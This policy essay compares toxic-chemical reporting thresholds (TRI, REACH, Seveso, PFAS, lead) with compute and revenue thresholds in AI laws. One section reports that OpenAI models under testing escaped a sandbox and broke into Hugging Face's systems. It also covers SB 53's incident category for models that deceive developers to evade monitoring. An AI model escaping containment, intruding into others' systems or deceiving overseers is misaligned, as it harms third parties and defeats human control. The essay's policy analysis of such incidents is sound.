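The American state laws apply their heaviest duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An earlier version of California's SB 53 set the threshold at $100 million, and New York's legislature first passed a test based on whether a developer had spent $100 million on computing for training.

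The American AI laws grant relief automatically, as REACH's one-tonne threshold does, but they excuse a developer from the heavier duties because it earns little, however much compute its model took. The chemical exemptions depend on how much of a substance a company makes, so a multinational can use them as freely as a two-person firm. REACH charges small companies lower fees but requires the same data from them.

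Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a developer can afford a compliance department, but a poor guide to what its models can do. Investors could pay the roughly $70 million for a training run of 10^26 operations before the developer had sold anything. The test also lags because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company with revenue of $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 will not count as large until January 2028.

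If companies had to apply for an exemption, a regulator could review such a company before excusing it. California requires a transparency report even from small developers, but only when the model is finished. An application before training would give the state earlier notice and a chance to set conditions. The state might, for example, exempt a developer only while it kept the model's parameters on its own servers, much as EPA holds a manufacturer to the uses and controls in its application. The state could manage the workload, since EPA receives more than 200 low-volume applications a year and probably only a handful of developers with modest revenue train models this large.

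Judging the applications would be harder. By 1995 EPA had reviewed more than 25,000 new chemicals, and it could estimate a new molecule's behaviour from similar ones. An AI regulator considering an untrained model would know the planned compute, the developer's intentions and perhaps the results from the developer's last model. If developers had to show that their models would pose no unreasonable risk, the regulator might have to refuse nearly all of them or accept their assurances without evidence.

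The EU's procedure for contesting the systemic-risk presumption is already similar to applying for an exemption, and the extra duties apply until the Commission accepts the developer's case. This seems a better default than California's for a model that may be dangerous, though it is harder on a start-up with few lawyers.

Case-by-case review can also lead to bad decisions. EPA could have refused any of the 600 PFAS exemptions, but it later concluded that 30 days was too short to assess that kind of chemical. The exemptions had no expiry date, so EPA had to ask companies to give them up. An exemption for an AI developer should probably lapse after about a year, so that the developer has to reapply and evaluators can use what they have learned since.

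## How the US toxic release threshold works and why it was lowered for some chemicals

The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) is a public register of the toxic chemicals that American factories, mines and power plants release or manage as waste. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The usual reporting threshold is 25,000 pounds a year, but for dioxins it is a tenth of a gram.

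### What triggers a report

A paint factory deciding whether it must report a solvent first checks whether the solvent is on the TRI list. The list began with more than 300 chemicals and 20 chemical categories and has roughly doubled since. The factory then checks whether its industry is covered. The law originally covered only manufacturers, but EPA added seven more industries in 1997, including metal mining and power generation from coal and oil. The factory must report only if it also has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees.

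If the factory meets all these conditions, it adds up how much of the solvent it handled during the calendar year. The threshold is 25,000 pounds for a chemical that it manufactures (which includes importing it or producing it as a by-product) or processes into something it sells, and 10,000 pounds for a chemical that it "otherwise uses", for example to clean machinery. Each activity has its own threshold, so a factory that puts 20,000 pounds of solvent into paint and cleans its tanks with another 9,000 pounds does not have to file a report.

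*Lead and TRI Reporting*, NMFRC's guide for metal finishers, explains that the amount handled determines only whether a site must report. The form covers releases to air, water and land, and waste that the site recycles, treats or sends elsewhere. The law doesn't require companies to measure these quantities, so they can use data they already have or make reasonable estimates.

Congress phased in the main reporting threshold, setting it at 75,000 pounds for 1987, 50,000 for 1988 and 25,000 from 1989, so the biggest handlers reported first. The 10,000-pound threshold applied from the beginning.

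### Chemicals that outlast the year

Ten years later the inventory still had very little data on some notorious pollutants. According to EPA's *Persistent Bioaccumulative Toxic (PBT) Chemicals; Final Rule* (1999), facilities nationwide filed 29 reports on mercury and its compounds for 1997 and six on PCBs, a group of chemicals once common in electrical equipment. Few sites handled enough of either to reach the reporting threshold.

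A yearly threshold works less well for chemicals that last longer, because more of the chemical builds up in the environment. If a plant steadily releases 100 pounds of a chemical a year, and half of what is in the environment breaks down every two months, the amount there levels off at about 24 pounds. With a half-life of ten years, it would level off at about 1,400 pounds. Mercury never breaks down, because it is an element.

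Living things can then concentrate what remains. Scientists measure this with the bioaccumulation factor, a chemical's concentration in an organism's tissue divided by its concentration in the surrounding water. At a factor of 1,000, one part per billion in a lake becomes one part per million in its fish.

EPA's 1999 rule lowered the reporting thresholds for toxic chemicals that were both persistent and bioaccumulative. A chemical counted as persistent if its half-life was at least two months in water, soil or sediment, or two days in air. It counted as bioaccumulative if its bioaccumulation factor was at least 1,000. International agreements to ban or restrict chemicals generally used stricter criteria, such as a half-life of six months and a factor of 5,000, but EPA thought these were too narrow for a law that only collects information. EPA used the stricter criteria to identify a subset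 of highly persistent and bioaccumulative chemicals.

| Chemicals | Half-life in water, soil or sediment | Bioaccumulation factor | Yearly limit | How many times lower than 25,000 pounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most listed chemicals | No criterion | No criterion | 25,000 pounds (10,000 for other use) | 1 |
| PBT chemicals, such as the weedkiller trifluralin | At least 2 months | At least 1,000 | 100 pounds | 250 |
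| Highly persistent and bioaccumulative chemicals, such as mercury and PCBs | At least 6 months | At least 5,000 | 10 pounds | 2,500 |
| Dioxins and similar compounds | At least 6 months | At least 5,000 | 0.1 gram | About 113 million |

### How EPA arrived at the new limits

EPA first considered what the reporting thresholds should be if paperwork cost nothing, and settled on close to zero for the worst group of chemicals. Many commenters on the draft wanted exactly zero, but EPA thought it might be technically impossible for a site to establish that it handled none of a chemical, and feared that many sites would report some amount just to be safe. It chose one pound as the practical equivalent of zero.

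EPA then needed a limit for the other PBT chemicals. After a year, a quarter of a chemical with a six-month half-life remains, compared with one sixty-fourth of a chemical with a two-month half-life, a sixteenfold difference. The bioaccumulation criteria differ by a factor of five. EPA couldn't say how persistence and bioaccumulation combine, and the limits apply to amounts handled rather than released, so it chose a factor of ten, which gave limits of one pound and ten pounds.

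EPA estimated that reporting limits of 1 and 10 pounds would cost $355 million in the first year and $193 million a year after that. Multiplying both limits by ten reduced those costs to $191 million and $105 million. EPA would lose many reports on mercury, but every covered industry would still send some. Another tenfold increase would have cut costs by roughly half, but the inventory would no longer have covered mercury from factory boilers. EPA therefore chose 10 and 100 pounds. It compared only limits a factor of ten apart because its data were too poor to distinguish a limit of 35 pounds from one of 50.

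EPA set the limit for dioxins at 0.1 gram because they form in tiny amounts, mostly as unwanted by-products of burning and some industrial processes. It expected that even a one-gram limit would produce no reports from pulp mills or hazardous-waste incinerators. The ordinary limit of 25,000 pounds, or about 11.3 million grams, is about 113 million times higher. That ratio reflects the small amounts of dioxins that industry produces as well as how harmful they are.

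EPA estimated that, under such a low limit, thousands of food processors might have to report the traces of dioxin that past pollution has left in meat and dairy products. It therefore counted only dioxins that a site creates or that contaminated a chemical during its manufacture.

EPA also removed several reporting concessions for PBT chemicals, including a short form for sites with little waste and the option to report some quantities as ranges. The most important was the "de minimis" exemption, which let sites ignore a chemical that made up less than 1% of a mixture, or 0.1% for carcinogens. Even at very low concentrations, a chemical can add up to a large quantity if a site handles enough material. American coal contains very roughly 0.1 parts per million of mercury, so a power station that burns five million tons of coal a year takes in about 1,000 pounds of mercury.

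Many commenters argued that EPA should have to show that releases at the new limits posed a real risk. EPA replied that Congress wanted communities to have the facts and decide which risks to accept. It added that requiring a company to report takes less evidence than requiring it to change how it operates. This reasoning seems right for a threshold that only determines who must report, but it would be a weak defence of a ban set at 10 pounds.

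### The fight over lead

EPA's *Lead and Lead Compounds; Lowering of Reporting Thresholds* (2001) reduced the reporting threshold for lead to 100 pounds, except for lead in stainless steel, brass and bronze, which kept the old thresholds. EPA made this exception because it was already reviewing a petition about those alloys and wanted to finish the review first, not because it had found the lead in them harmless. Commenters asked for the same treatment for aluminium alloys, ceramics and other products, but EPA refused because they had supplied no supporting data.

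EPA originally proposed a limit of 10 pounds because it considered lead both highly persistent and highly bioaccumulative. Critics disputed both points. EPA's definition makes every metal persistent, since an element can't break down. One critic observed that carbon can't break down either, so the same logic would make every organic compound persistent. EPA answered that a lead compound is harmful because of the lead, which remains whatever the compound turns into, while the harm from an organic compound depends on how its atoms are arranged. This is a good answer, but it means the persistence test can't distinguish one metal from another.

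The decision then depended on bioaccumulation, and the measurements varied widely. Lead's bioaccumulation factor was 42 and 45 in two species of freshwater fish, 499 to 1,700 in four freshwater invertebrates, as high as 4,985 in blue mussels and above 10,000 in some algae. Critics argued that lead in the environment mostly binds to soil and sediment, where organisms can't absorb it. EPA replied that lead is more mobile in acidic soils with little clay, and that such soils are common in the United States. It also pointed to 26 official warnings about lead in fish and shellfish.

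EPA's best evidence that lead accumulates in the body came from people. Lead has a half-life of about 25 days in human blood but more than 25 years in bone, and it can return from bone to the blood during pregnancy. EPA asked for comments on these data, and nobody challenged them. It classified lead as bioaccumulative but put off deciding whether it was highly bioaccumulative, so it set the reporting threshold at 100 pounds. Environmental Defense (now the Environmental Defense Fund) welcomed the rule and noted that EPA might later lower the threshold to 10 pounds.

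The critics had a point about the method. EPA's own *Framework for Metals Risk Assessment* (2007) later concluded that the science did not support using bioaccumulation factors as general cut-offs for metals. This matters less for lead, because the human evidence is strong enough without the mussel data.

EPA expected 9,813 new lead reports a year, more than half of them from makers of electrical equipment and basic metals. Only about 1,900 sites had reported lead for 1998. EPA estimated that the new reports would cost industry $80 million in the first year and $40 million a year afterwards, or about $4,100 per report.

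Commenters said EPA had overlooked whole trades, including stained-glass makers and organ builders, and EPA revised its figures for several of them. Commenters also found a footnote in the draft analysis estimating that 35,376 more sites would have to report if natural gas contained as much lead as some emissions data implied. EPA then found a study that had detected no lead in natural gas. Even if lead were present at the lowest level the study could detect, a heavy industrial user of gas would handle only 0.05 pounds of lead a year. When a threshold is very low, an error about a trace contaminant can multiply the number of sites covered.

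A more basic complaint was that EPA had not estimated how much lead the new reports would reveal or what the information was worth. EPA said it couldn't predict the releases without the reports, and that economists had no reliable way to value the information. The first answer is not fully convincing, because EPA had already run a survey of this kind for mercury. In 1999 it used its powers under the Clean Air Act to make coal-fired power plants above 25 megawatts analyse the mercury in their coal, and it made a sample of them test their chimney emissions. A similar survey for lead would have been slower and less complete than 9,813 reports, but it could have shown whether the reports were worth having.

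EPA published the lead rule three days before President Clinton left office. The Bush administration reviewed it and decided in April 2001 to keep it (Waste360, *EPA to Proceed with Lead Emissions Rule*, 2001). According to STERC, a resource centre for the metal-finishing industry, industry groups called the decision a political gesture to placate environmentalists. The new head of EPA, Christine Todd Whitman, said she expected the rule to produce real decreases in lead emissions.

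### What the lower limits brought to light

The first reports under the 1999 rule covered the year 2000. Thousands of sites had to report persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) chemicals for the first time, according to GreenBiz's *TRI Data Shows Increase in U.S. Industry Toxic-Waste Production* (2002). These chemicals weighed so little that anyone who ranked sites by total pounds would have missed them. Illinois EPA counted 163,300 pounds of PBT chemicals for 2000, about a thousandth of the state's 174.3 million pounds of total releases and transfers.

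Probably the most useful discovery from the new reports was that Nevada's gold mines were among the country's larger sources of mercury in the air. Some gold ore contains mercury, which escapes when mines heat the ore. After the reports, several mining companies agreed with regulators to reduce their emissions, and Nevada made controls compulsory in 2006.

Changing a threshold also makes it harder to compare data from before and after the change. In its summary of the 2000 data, EPA (2018) left the affected PBT chemicals out of comparisons with earlier years, since the new thresholds alone could have caused an apparent rise. Whitman's prediction about lead is hard to check for the same reason. The inventory has data from after 2001, but most of the sites the rule was meant to reach had never reported lead before.

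EPA has rarely used this approach. Its *Persistent Bioaccumulative Toxic (PBT) Chemicals Rules Under the TRI Program* lists only one later rule of this kind, issued in 2016 for the flame retardant hexabromocyclododecane.

### PFAS, where an exemption mattered more than the number

Congress itself set the reporting threshold for PFAS, a group of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals. A December 2019 defence spending law added 172 of them to the TRI list from 2020, with a threshold of 100 pounds each. The law also adds other PFAS automatically when EPA takes certain actions on them, such as publishing a final toxicity value. By 2025, the list included more than 200 PFAS.

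Only a few dozen sites reported any PFAS for 2020, probably in part because the de minimis exemption still applied. EPA had added the chemicals without giving them the special status of the PBT group, so a company could ignore most PFAS in any mixture that contained less than 1% of them, however much of the mixture it used. In October 2023 EPA gave PFAS that status but kept the reporting threshold at 100 pounds. From the 2024 reporting year, companies could no longer use the exemption or the short form for PFAS.

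The limit still applies to each PFAS separately, so a site that handles 90 pounds each of 20 different PFAS, or 1,800 pounds in total, does not have to file a report. For dioxins, a site instead adds up all 17 compounds in the category.

### A lower compute threshold for biological models

Executive Order 14110, the revoked federal order on AI, made a similar exception for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the strings of letters that represent DNA or proteins. Such models can predict or design new sequences. Their threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, an analysis from a Georgetown University research centre, noted that biological models would therefore get more oversight than general-purpose ones.

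The order gives no reason for the factor of 1,000, and both figures were provisional until the Commerce Department set its own. One possible argument is potency, since a model trained only on genes and proteins may need far less compute to help design a dangerous pathogen than a chatbot trained on many unrelated subjects as well. The argument is plausible, but nobody had measured the difference as chemists measure a half-life.

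The other argument for a lower threshold is coverage, because biological models were much smaller than the leading language models. The largest publicly known in 2023, a Chinese protein model called xTrimoPGLM, had 100 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, which comes to 6 × 10^23 operations by the usual rule of thumb. Meta's best-known protein model used a little under 10^23. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered neither. EPA set the dioxin limit at 0.1 gram for much the same reason, because a higher limit would have produced no reports from whole industries.

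The TRI threshold for mercury is 2,500 times lower than the ordinary one, so the order's factor of 1,000 is not extreme by comparison. But EPA had test results for mercury and could explain how it got from them to ten pounds. The order based its lower threshold on the kind of training data, which is weaker evidence of danger. That threshold could have applied to both a model for designing laundry enzymes and a model for designing viral proteins.

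The order applied its lower threshold only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, a condition that also worked rather like the de minimis exemption. Suppose a developer trains a general model with 10^25 operations and uses 5% of them on biological sequences. That is 5 × 10^23 operations on biology, five times the lower threshold, yet the order would have required no report because the data were not primarily biological. A rule that counted all compute used on biological data would close this gap. Developers would have to track this compute, which seems manageable because they choose the mix of training data.

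None of the main AI laws enacted so far has a lower threshold for biological models. The California, New York and Illinois laws cover only broadly trained, general models, so they exclude a specialised protein model even above 10^26 operations. The EU uses its 10^23 figure as a guide to which models are general-purpose, not as a threshold for biological ones.

In February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order, the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released a DNA model called Evo 2. It had 40 billion parameters, and training it on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters took roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations, 22 times the order's threshold. As a safety measure, its developers chose to leave viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. None of these laws would require the next developer to do the same or to report the training run.

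## The 2006 attempt to relax toxic release reporting, and who may change a threshold

EPA tightened toxic release reporting by lowering the thresholds for persistent chemicals in 1999 and for lead in 2001. In December 2006 it loosened the rules, letting thousands of sites stop publishing figures on their toxic waste. Congress cancelled the change in March 2009. AI policymakers now disagree about the same questions of who may change a threshold and what they should have to show first.

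### What the short form leaves out

A site that reaches a Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) threshold for a chemical normally files Form R, a detailed report that gives the site's releases and other waste of that chemical in pounds. Since the 1995 reporting year, a site with little waste has been able to file Form A instead, which names the site and the chemical but gives no quantities. On Form A, a manager certifies that the waste stayed under a limit.

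Form A works in law as a second reporting threshold, which the proposal that led to the 2006 rule calls an "alternate threshold" of one million pounds (EPA 2005). A site must normally file a full report on a chemical if it handles more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or 10,000 for some uses. If the site's waste of that chemical stays under the Form A limit, the threshold rises to one million pounds. Raising the waste limit therefore moves more sites to the million-pound threshold.

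| Chemicals | Form A limit before the rule | 2005 proposal | December 2006 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chemicals | 500 pounds of waste a year | 5,000 pounds | 5,000 pounds, of which at most 2,000 released |
| Persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) chemicals, such as mercury | No short form | 500 pounds, none of it released | 500 pounds, none of it released |
| Dioxins | No short form | No change | No change |

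Waste here means everything the site released, recycled, treated or burned for energy, on site or elsewhere. Under the 2005 proposal, a factory could have released all 5,000 pounds into the air without publishing a figure. The final rule capped releases at 2,000 pounds, according to EPA's *TRI Burden Reduction Rule*, a summary of the rule and its repeal. For mercury, which has a reporting threshold of 10 pounds, the rule let a site recycle up to 500 pounds a year without disclosing the amount, provided it released none.

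Suppose a paint factory processes 60,000 pounds of toluene, a solvent, in a year. About 1,900 pounds evaporate into the air and 2,600 pounds go to a recycler, for a total of 4,500 pounds of waste. Under the old limit, the factory had to file Form R. Its neighbours could look up the 1,900 pounds, compare that amount with the year before, and see how much came from chimneys and how much from leaks. They could also see who received the other 2,600 pounds.

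Under the 2006 rule, the same factory could file Form A, which would give its name, the chemical's name (toluene) and a manager's signature. Neighbours would learn only that it had released between zero and 2,000 pounds. If it had released 200 pounds the year before, they could not tell that its emissions had risen more than ninefold.

The factory would not have saved much work. To certify truthfully that total waste was below 5,000 pounds and releases were below 2,000 pounds, the manager still had to make most of the same estimates.

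### Less than 1% of the pounds, a quarter of the reports

EPA estimated that the change would save industry about $5.9 million a year and remove figures for less than 1% of the pounds released nationwide. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted reports instead of pounds. In November 2007 it estimated that sites could replace about 22,200 detailed reports with the short form, roughly a quarter of all reports filed. More than 3,500 sites would no longer have to give a figure for any chemical, and 75 counties could end up with no TRI quantities at all. GAO's figures are maximums because they assume that every eligible site would switch.

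The two estimates are compatible. If each of the 22,200 reports had covered 2,000 pounds of releases, the most the rule allowed, the total would have been 44 million pounds. That is about 1% of the roughly 4.3 billion pounds that American sites reported releasing in 2005. Most reports come from smaller sites across the country, but metal mines, power stations and large chemical plants account for most of the pounds released.

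Which share matters depends on who is using the register. An economist studying national trends would hardly have noticed the missing amounts. But Congress passed the law after Bhopal so that people living near a plant could find out what it released, and a national total is of little use to them. The missing amounts could also add up locally. Ten workshops in one industrial district could each release 2,000 pounds of the same solvent, 20,000 pounds in all, without any of them publishing the amount.

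The savings look small by comparison. The $5.9 million comes to about $270 for each of the 22,200 reports, and GAO put the average saving at less than $900 a site. The rule was easier to defend for PBT chemicals, because a site could use the short form only if it released none of the chemical. That gave companies a reason to recycle mercury rather than bury it. But for other chemicals, EPA was giving up a lot of local information to save companies very little money.

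Twelve states, led by New York, sued EPA in November 2007 to overturn the rule. Before the court decided the case, Congress restored the earlier requirements in the Omnibus Appropriations Act of 2009, a little over two years after EPA had relaxed them.

### The test for changing a TRI threshold

The law that created the inventory lets EPA change a threshold, mainly on the condition that the new one still brings in reports on a substantial majority of the chemical's total releases from all the sites the law covers. The law does not define "substantial majority".

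If five large plants release a total of 950,000 pounds of one chemical and 100 small sites release 500 pounds each, EPA could excuse all the small sites and still have figures for 95% of the releases. But if 1,000 sites each release 1,000 pounds of another chemical, excusing sites of that size would leave EPA with no figures for that chemical, so the change would fail the test.

The first case also shows the test's main weakness, which is that it counts pounds across the whole country. EPA can therefore satisfy it even if 100 neighbourhoods lose their figures, and could defend the 2006 rule for this reason. To protect local information, Congress could have required a second check, such as a minimum share of counties that would keep at least one full report.

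The test prevents EPA from making only a token cut to a threshold. A fivefold cut in the mercury threshold, from 25,000 pounds to 5,000, would still have missed even a very large coal-fired power station, which takes in only about 1,000 pounds of mercury a year. A threshold that left out most mercury releases would have failed the test. However, the test does not stop EPA from setting a threshold too low. In 1999, EPA kept the thresholds at 10 and 100 pounds, rather than 1 and 10, mainly because of cost.

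The test applies to each chemical separately, so good data on toluene cannot make up for poor data on mercury. It also requires EPA to estimate what a new threshold would miss, whether the agency raises or lowers it, which gives opponents an estimate to check. GAO's 2007 criticism was effective because it measured the same change by the number of reports and places instead of pounds.

### Who may move a compute threshold

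Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the 10^25 compute threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law. The delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend by another three. The Commission is supposed to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In December 2026 it was still 10^25.

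"State of the art" is a much looser test than a substantial majority of releases. Article 51(3) gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but these can support opposite changes. Better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient chips make compute cheaper, so more companies exceed the threshold, and the Commission would have reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leaders. The Commission could use these reasons to justify almost any threshold, including the current one.

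California considered letting its attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, and its AI safety bill, SB 53, still included that power in July 2025 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Lawmakers had removed it by September, and the committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal among several changes meant to satisfy opponents. They replaced the power with a yearly review by the California Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes to the legislature. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of report deadlines, showed no report from this review filed as of August 2026.

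The California Department of Technology must recommend definitions that ensure "frontier model" still refers to models at the frontier of AI development and "large frontier developer" still refers to well-resourced companies. It must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and align with a federal definition where that fits the purposes of the state law. If Congress chose 10^25, the department would have to recommend the same figure unless it found a conflict with those purposes.

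A threshold tied to the largest training runs will tend to rise as those runs grow. Suppose a model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the legislature raises the threshold to 10^27. The developer no longer has to report accidents involving that model, even though its capabilities have not changed. That makes sense only if society has become better at coping with such models. EPA would not raise the toluene threshold merely because the biggest factories had started to handle more toluene.

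Leaving the decision to the legislature is also slow. A California bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. By then, if the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will be about four times as large as they were when the department made its first recommendations.

The TRI arrangement seems better than California's. EPA could move a threshold in either direction, but it had to meet a test that outsiders could check, and Congress could overrule it. The EU also allows changes in either direction and lets its legislature overrule them, but it doesn't require such a test. There is still a reasonable case for accepting the delay in California's arrangement, because an agency that can tighten a threshold can usually relax it too, as EPA did in 2006, and California's attorney general might have used the power to excuse companies rather than to add them.

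The test is hard to copy for AI because it needs a total. EPA can estimate how many pounds of a chemical American industry releases, but nobody can add up the hazard from AI models. A legislature could instead require the threshold to cover the models that handle a substantial majority of AI use in the state. That would measure exposure more than hazard, and it would not count a dangerous model that its developer kept for internal use. Alternatively, the legislature could require the threshold to cover every model that scores close to the best on independent tests. A regulator who wanted to raise the threshold would then have to name the models that would drop out.

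### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

In October 2026, a federal AI safety bill drafted by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, leaked in Washington. Anthropic wants federal law to cover large developers starting at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the three state laws. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Sacks could accept some of the bill's ideas if they applied only to companies at the frontier.

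Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he pointed out that leading models now take roughly 10^27 operations to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He argued that large laboratories could afford compliance more easily than small firms, so the rules would help companies that were already ahead.

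He is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier. A well-funded start-up can already afford a run of that size, and the price is probably falling. If compute were the only test, the number of companies covered would keep growing.

But his comparison with today's leading models omits what 10^25 operations can now achieve. If better algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, as estimated, progress since October 2023 is equivalent to multiplying compute by nearly 19. A run of about 5 × 10^24 operations today would then match one of 10^26 when President Biden signed his executive order, so Anthropic's 10^25 is a slightly looser threshold than the order's 10^26 was in 2023. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be badly wrong for 10^25 to be a drastic tightening.

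A revenue test is an easier way to protect start-ups than a higher compute threshold, and a federal law could combine a compute threshold of 10^25 with a revenue test like the one in the state laws. A start-up with rich investors could still train a dangerous model, so some basic requirement, such as reporting accidents, should probably apply to everyone above the compute threshold.

How low the threshold should be also depends on what the law does to companies above it. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) describes a June framework in which Anthropic went well beyond reporting and called for government authority to stop risky models. If the same threshold applied to that power, small developers would have more reason to worry about 10^25. Congress could separate the two by requiring accident reports from 10^25 and letting the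 government block a release only where tests had found dangerous capabilities.

Some safety advocates had the opposite complaint about Anthropic's draft. They said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### California's report and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this to the state. People have explained this in two ways, which lead to different amendments.

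Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blames the 10^26 compute threshold for the gap. He says that *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report California published on 18 November, does the same. This reading supports Anthropic's case for a 10^25 threshold, but it may still be correct.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points instead to the kinds of incident that the law covers. The committee's September analysis of SB 53 sets out four:

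- Someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The risk must be one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and someone is killed or injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

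The break-in caused no reported injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, which rules out the first three. The fourth comes closer to applying, but OpenAI was running an evaluation at the time, and KQED reads the law as excluding evaluations. A lawyer could dispute that exclusion, because the evaluation measured hacking skill and nobody had asked the models to escape. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state still concluded the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

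On the state's reading of these definitions, OpenAI would have had no duty to report even if the law had covered every model above 10^20 operations. The compute threshold could still be a second obstacle, because the law requires reports only about a developer's frontier models. OpenAI doesn't normally publish its training compute, but if the models involved took less than 10^26 operations to train, the legislature would have to change both the threshold and the definition of an incident to require a report.

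Lawmakers also narrowed the definition shortly before they passed the bill. The September analysis lists, among the late concessions, limiting some categories of incident to those that result in harm. This fits badly with the law's purpose. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence about AI risks on which to base later policy. Near misses are some of the most useful evidence of that kind, and the state learned of this one because the two companies chose to make it public. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, which it had earlier opposed, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

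The November report resulted from the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the report with advice from four outside experts and the state's emergency services office. Its main recommendations are listed in the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report recommends that California set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also recommends that the state expand incident reporting, order emergency shutdowns, and be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

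Standards that apply to every AI company would need no compute threshold. That would be a large change from SB 53, though it echoes Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, in which he wrote that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which has a threshold of 10^26 operations. If the legislature now adopts universal standards, it will still have to decide which companies must pay for independent testing, and a compute threshold is one of the few ways to decide that before a model exists.

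None of these recommendations has legal force yet. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The department's first yearly recommendations on the definitions are due around the same time, so legislators will probably consider the two together. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 might not get the next escape reported unless legislators also rewrite the definition of an incident.

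## Weighting a quantity by its potency

EPA gave mercury and dioxins their own, lower reporting thresholds. Another way to allow for potency is to keep one threshold and multiply each quantity by a weight before adding up:

weighted total = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + w₃q₃ + …

Here q is the quantity of a substance and w is its weight, which is larger for more potent substances. The duty applies when the weighted total reaches a set figure. For a site with only one chemical, a separate threshold and a weighted total give the same result. A mercury threshold of 10 pounds, for example, is equivalent to a threshold of 25,000 pounds at which each pound of mercury counts as 2,500. The methods can give different results for a site with several chemicals, because it can stay below every separate threshold and still reach the threshold for the weighted total.

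AI researchers have a similar measure, effective compute, which multiplies a model's training compute by a weight for the efficiency of its training methods. Whether it would make a better threshold than raw compute depends on why the potency weights in chemical and environmental law work.

### The Seveso rule for sites with several substances

In 1976 an accident at a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud of dioxin over nearby towns. EU law on major industrial accidents is still known by the town's name. The current version, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), sets two quantity thresholds for most of the dangerous substances it covers. A site that reaches the lower threshold must notify the authorities and adopt a policy for preventing accidents. A site that reaches the upper one must also write a safety report and an emergency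 plan. Both thresholds apply to the largest quantity likely to be on the site at any one time.

If no substance reaches its own threshold, the operator divides each substance's quantity by its threshold and adds the fractions. The duties apply if the sum is 1 or more. Each substance's weight is therefore 1 divided by its threshold.

Suppose a warehouse holds 3 tonnes of a chemical in the most poisonous class, which has a lower threshold of 5 tonnes, and 25 tonnes of a less poisonous one with a lower threshold of 50 tonnes. The sum is 3/5 + 25/50 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the lower-tier duties apply even though the site is below both thresholds. With the upper thresholds of 20 and 200 tonnes, the sum is 0.15 + 0.125 = 0.275, so the site does not need a safety report.

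If the warehouse also stores 8 tonnes of a flammable gas with a lower threshold of 10 tonnes, the gas adds 0.8 to a different sum. The directive has separate sums for health, physical and environmental hazards, and it covers a site if any of them reaches 1. A substance that is both poisonous and flammable counts towards both the health and physical sums. Separate sums make sense because there is no obvious way to convert tonnes of explosive into tonnes of poison. But a site that scores 0.9 on all three is not covered, even though a fire in its gas store could release the poison.

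The Seveso weights also reflect more than potency. The lower-tier threshold is 0.3 tonnes for phosgene, a poison gas, and 500 tonnes for methanol, so a tonne of phosgene counts as much as 1,667 tonnes of methanol. At the upper tier, the thresholds are 0.75 and 5,000 tonnes, and a tonne of phosgene counts as much as 6,667 tonnes of methanol. Each chemical's potency is the same at both tiers, so the ratios must partly reflect which sites legislators wanted to cover.

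### Dioxins measured against the worst of them

Dioxins and the related furans usually occur as mixtures. Toxicologists give each compound a weight, called a toxic equivalency factor, by comparing it with TCDD, the most toxic dioxin, which has a weight of 1. They multiply the amount of each compound by its weight and add the results to get the mixture's toxic equivalent.

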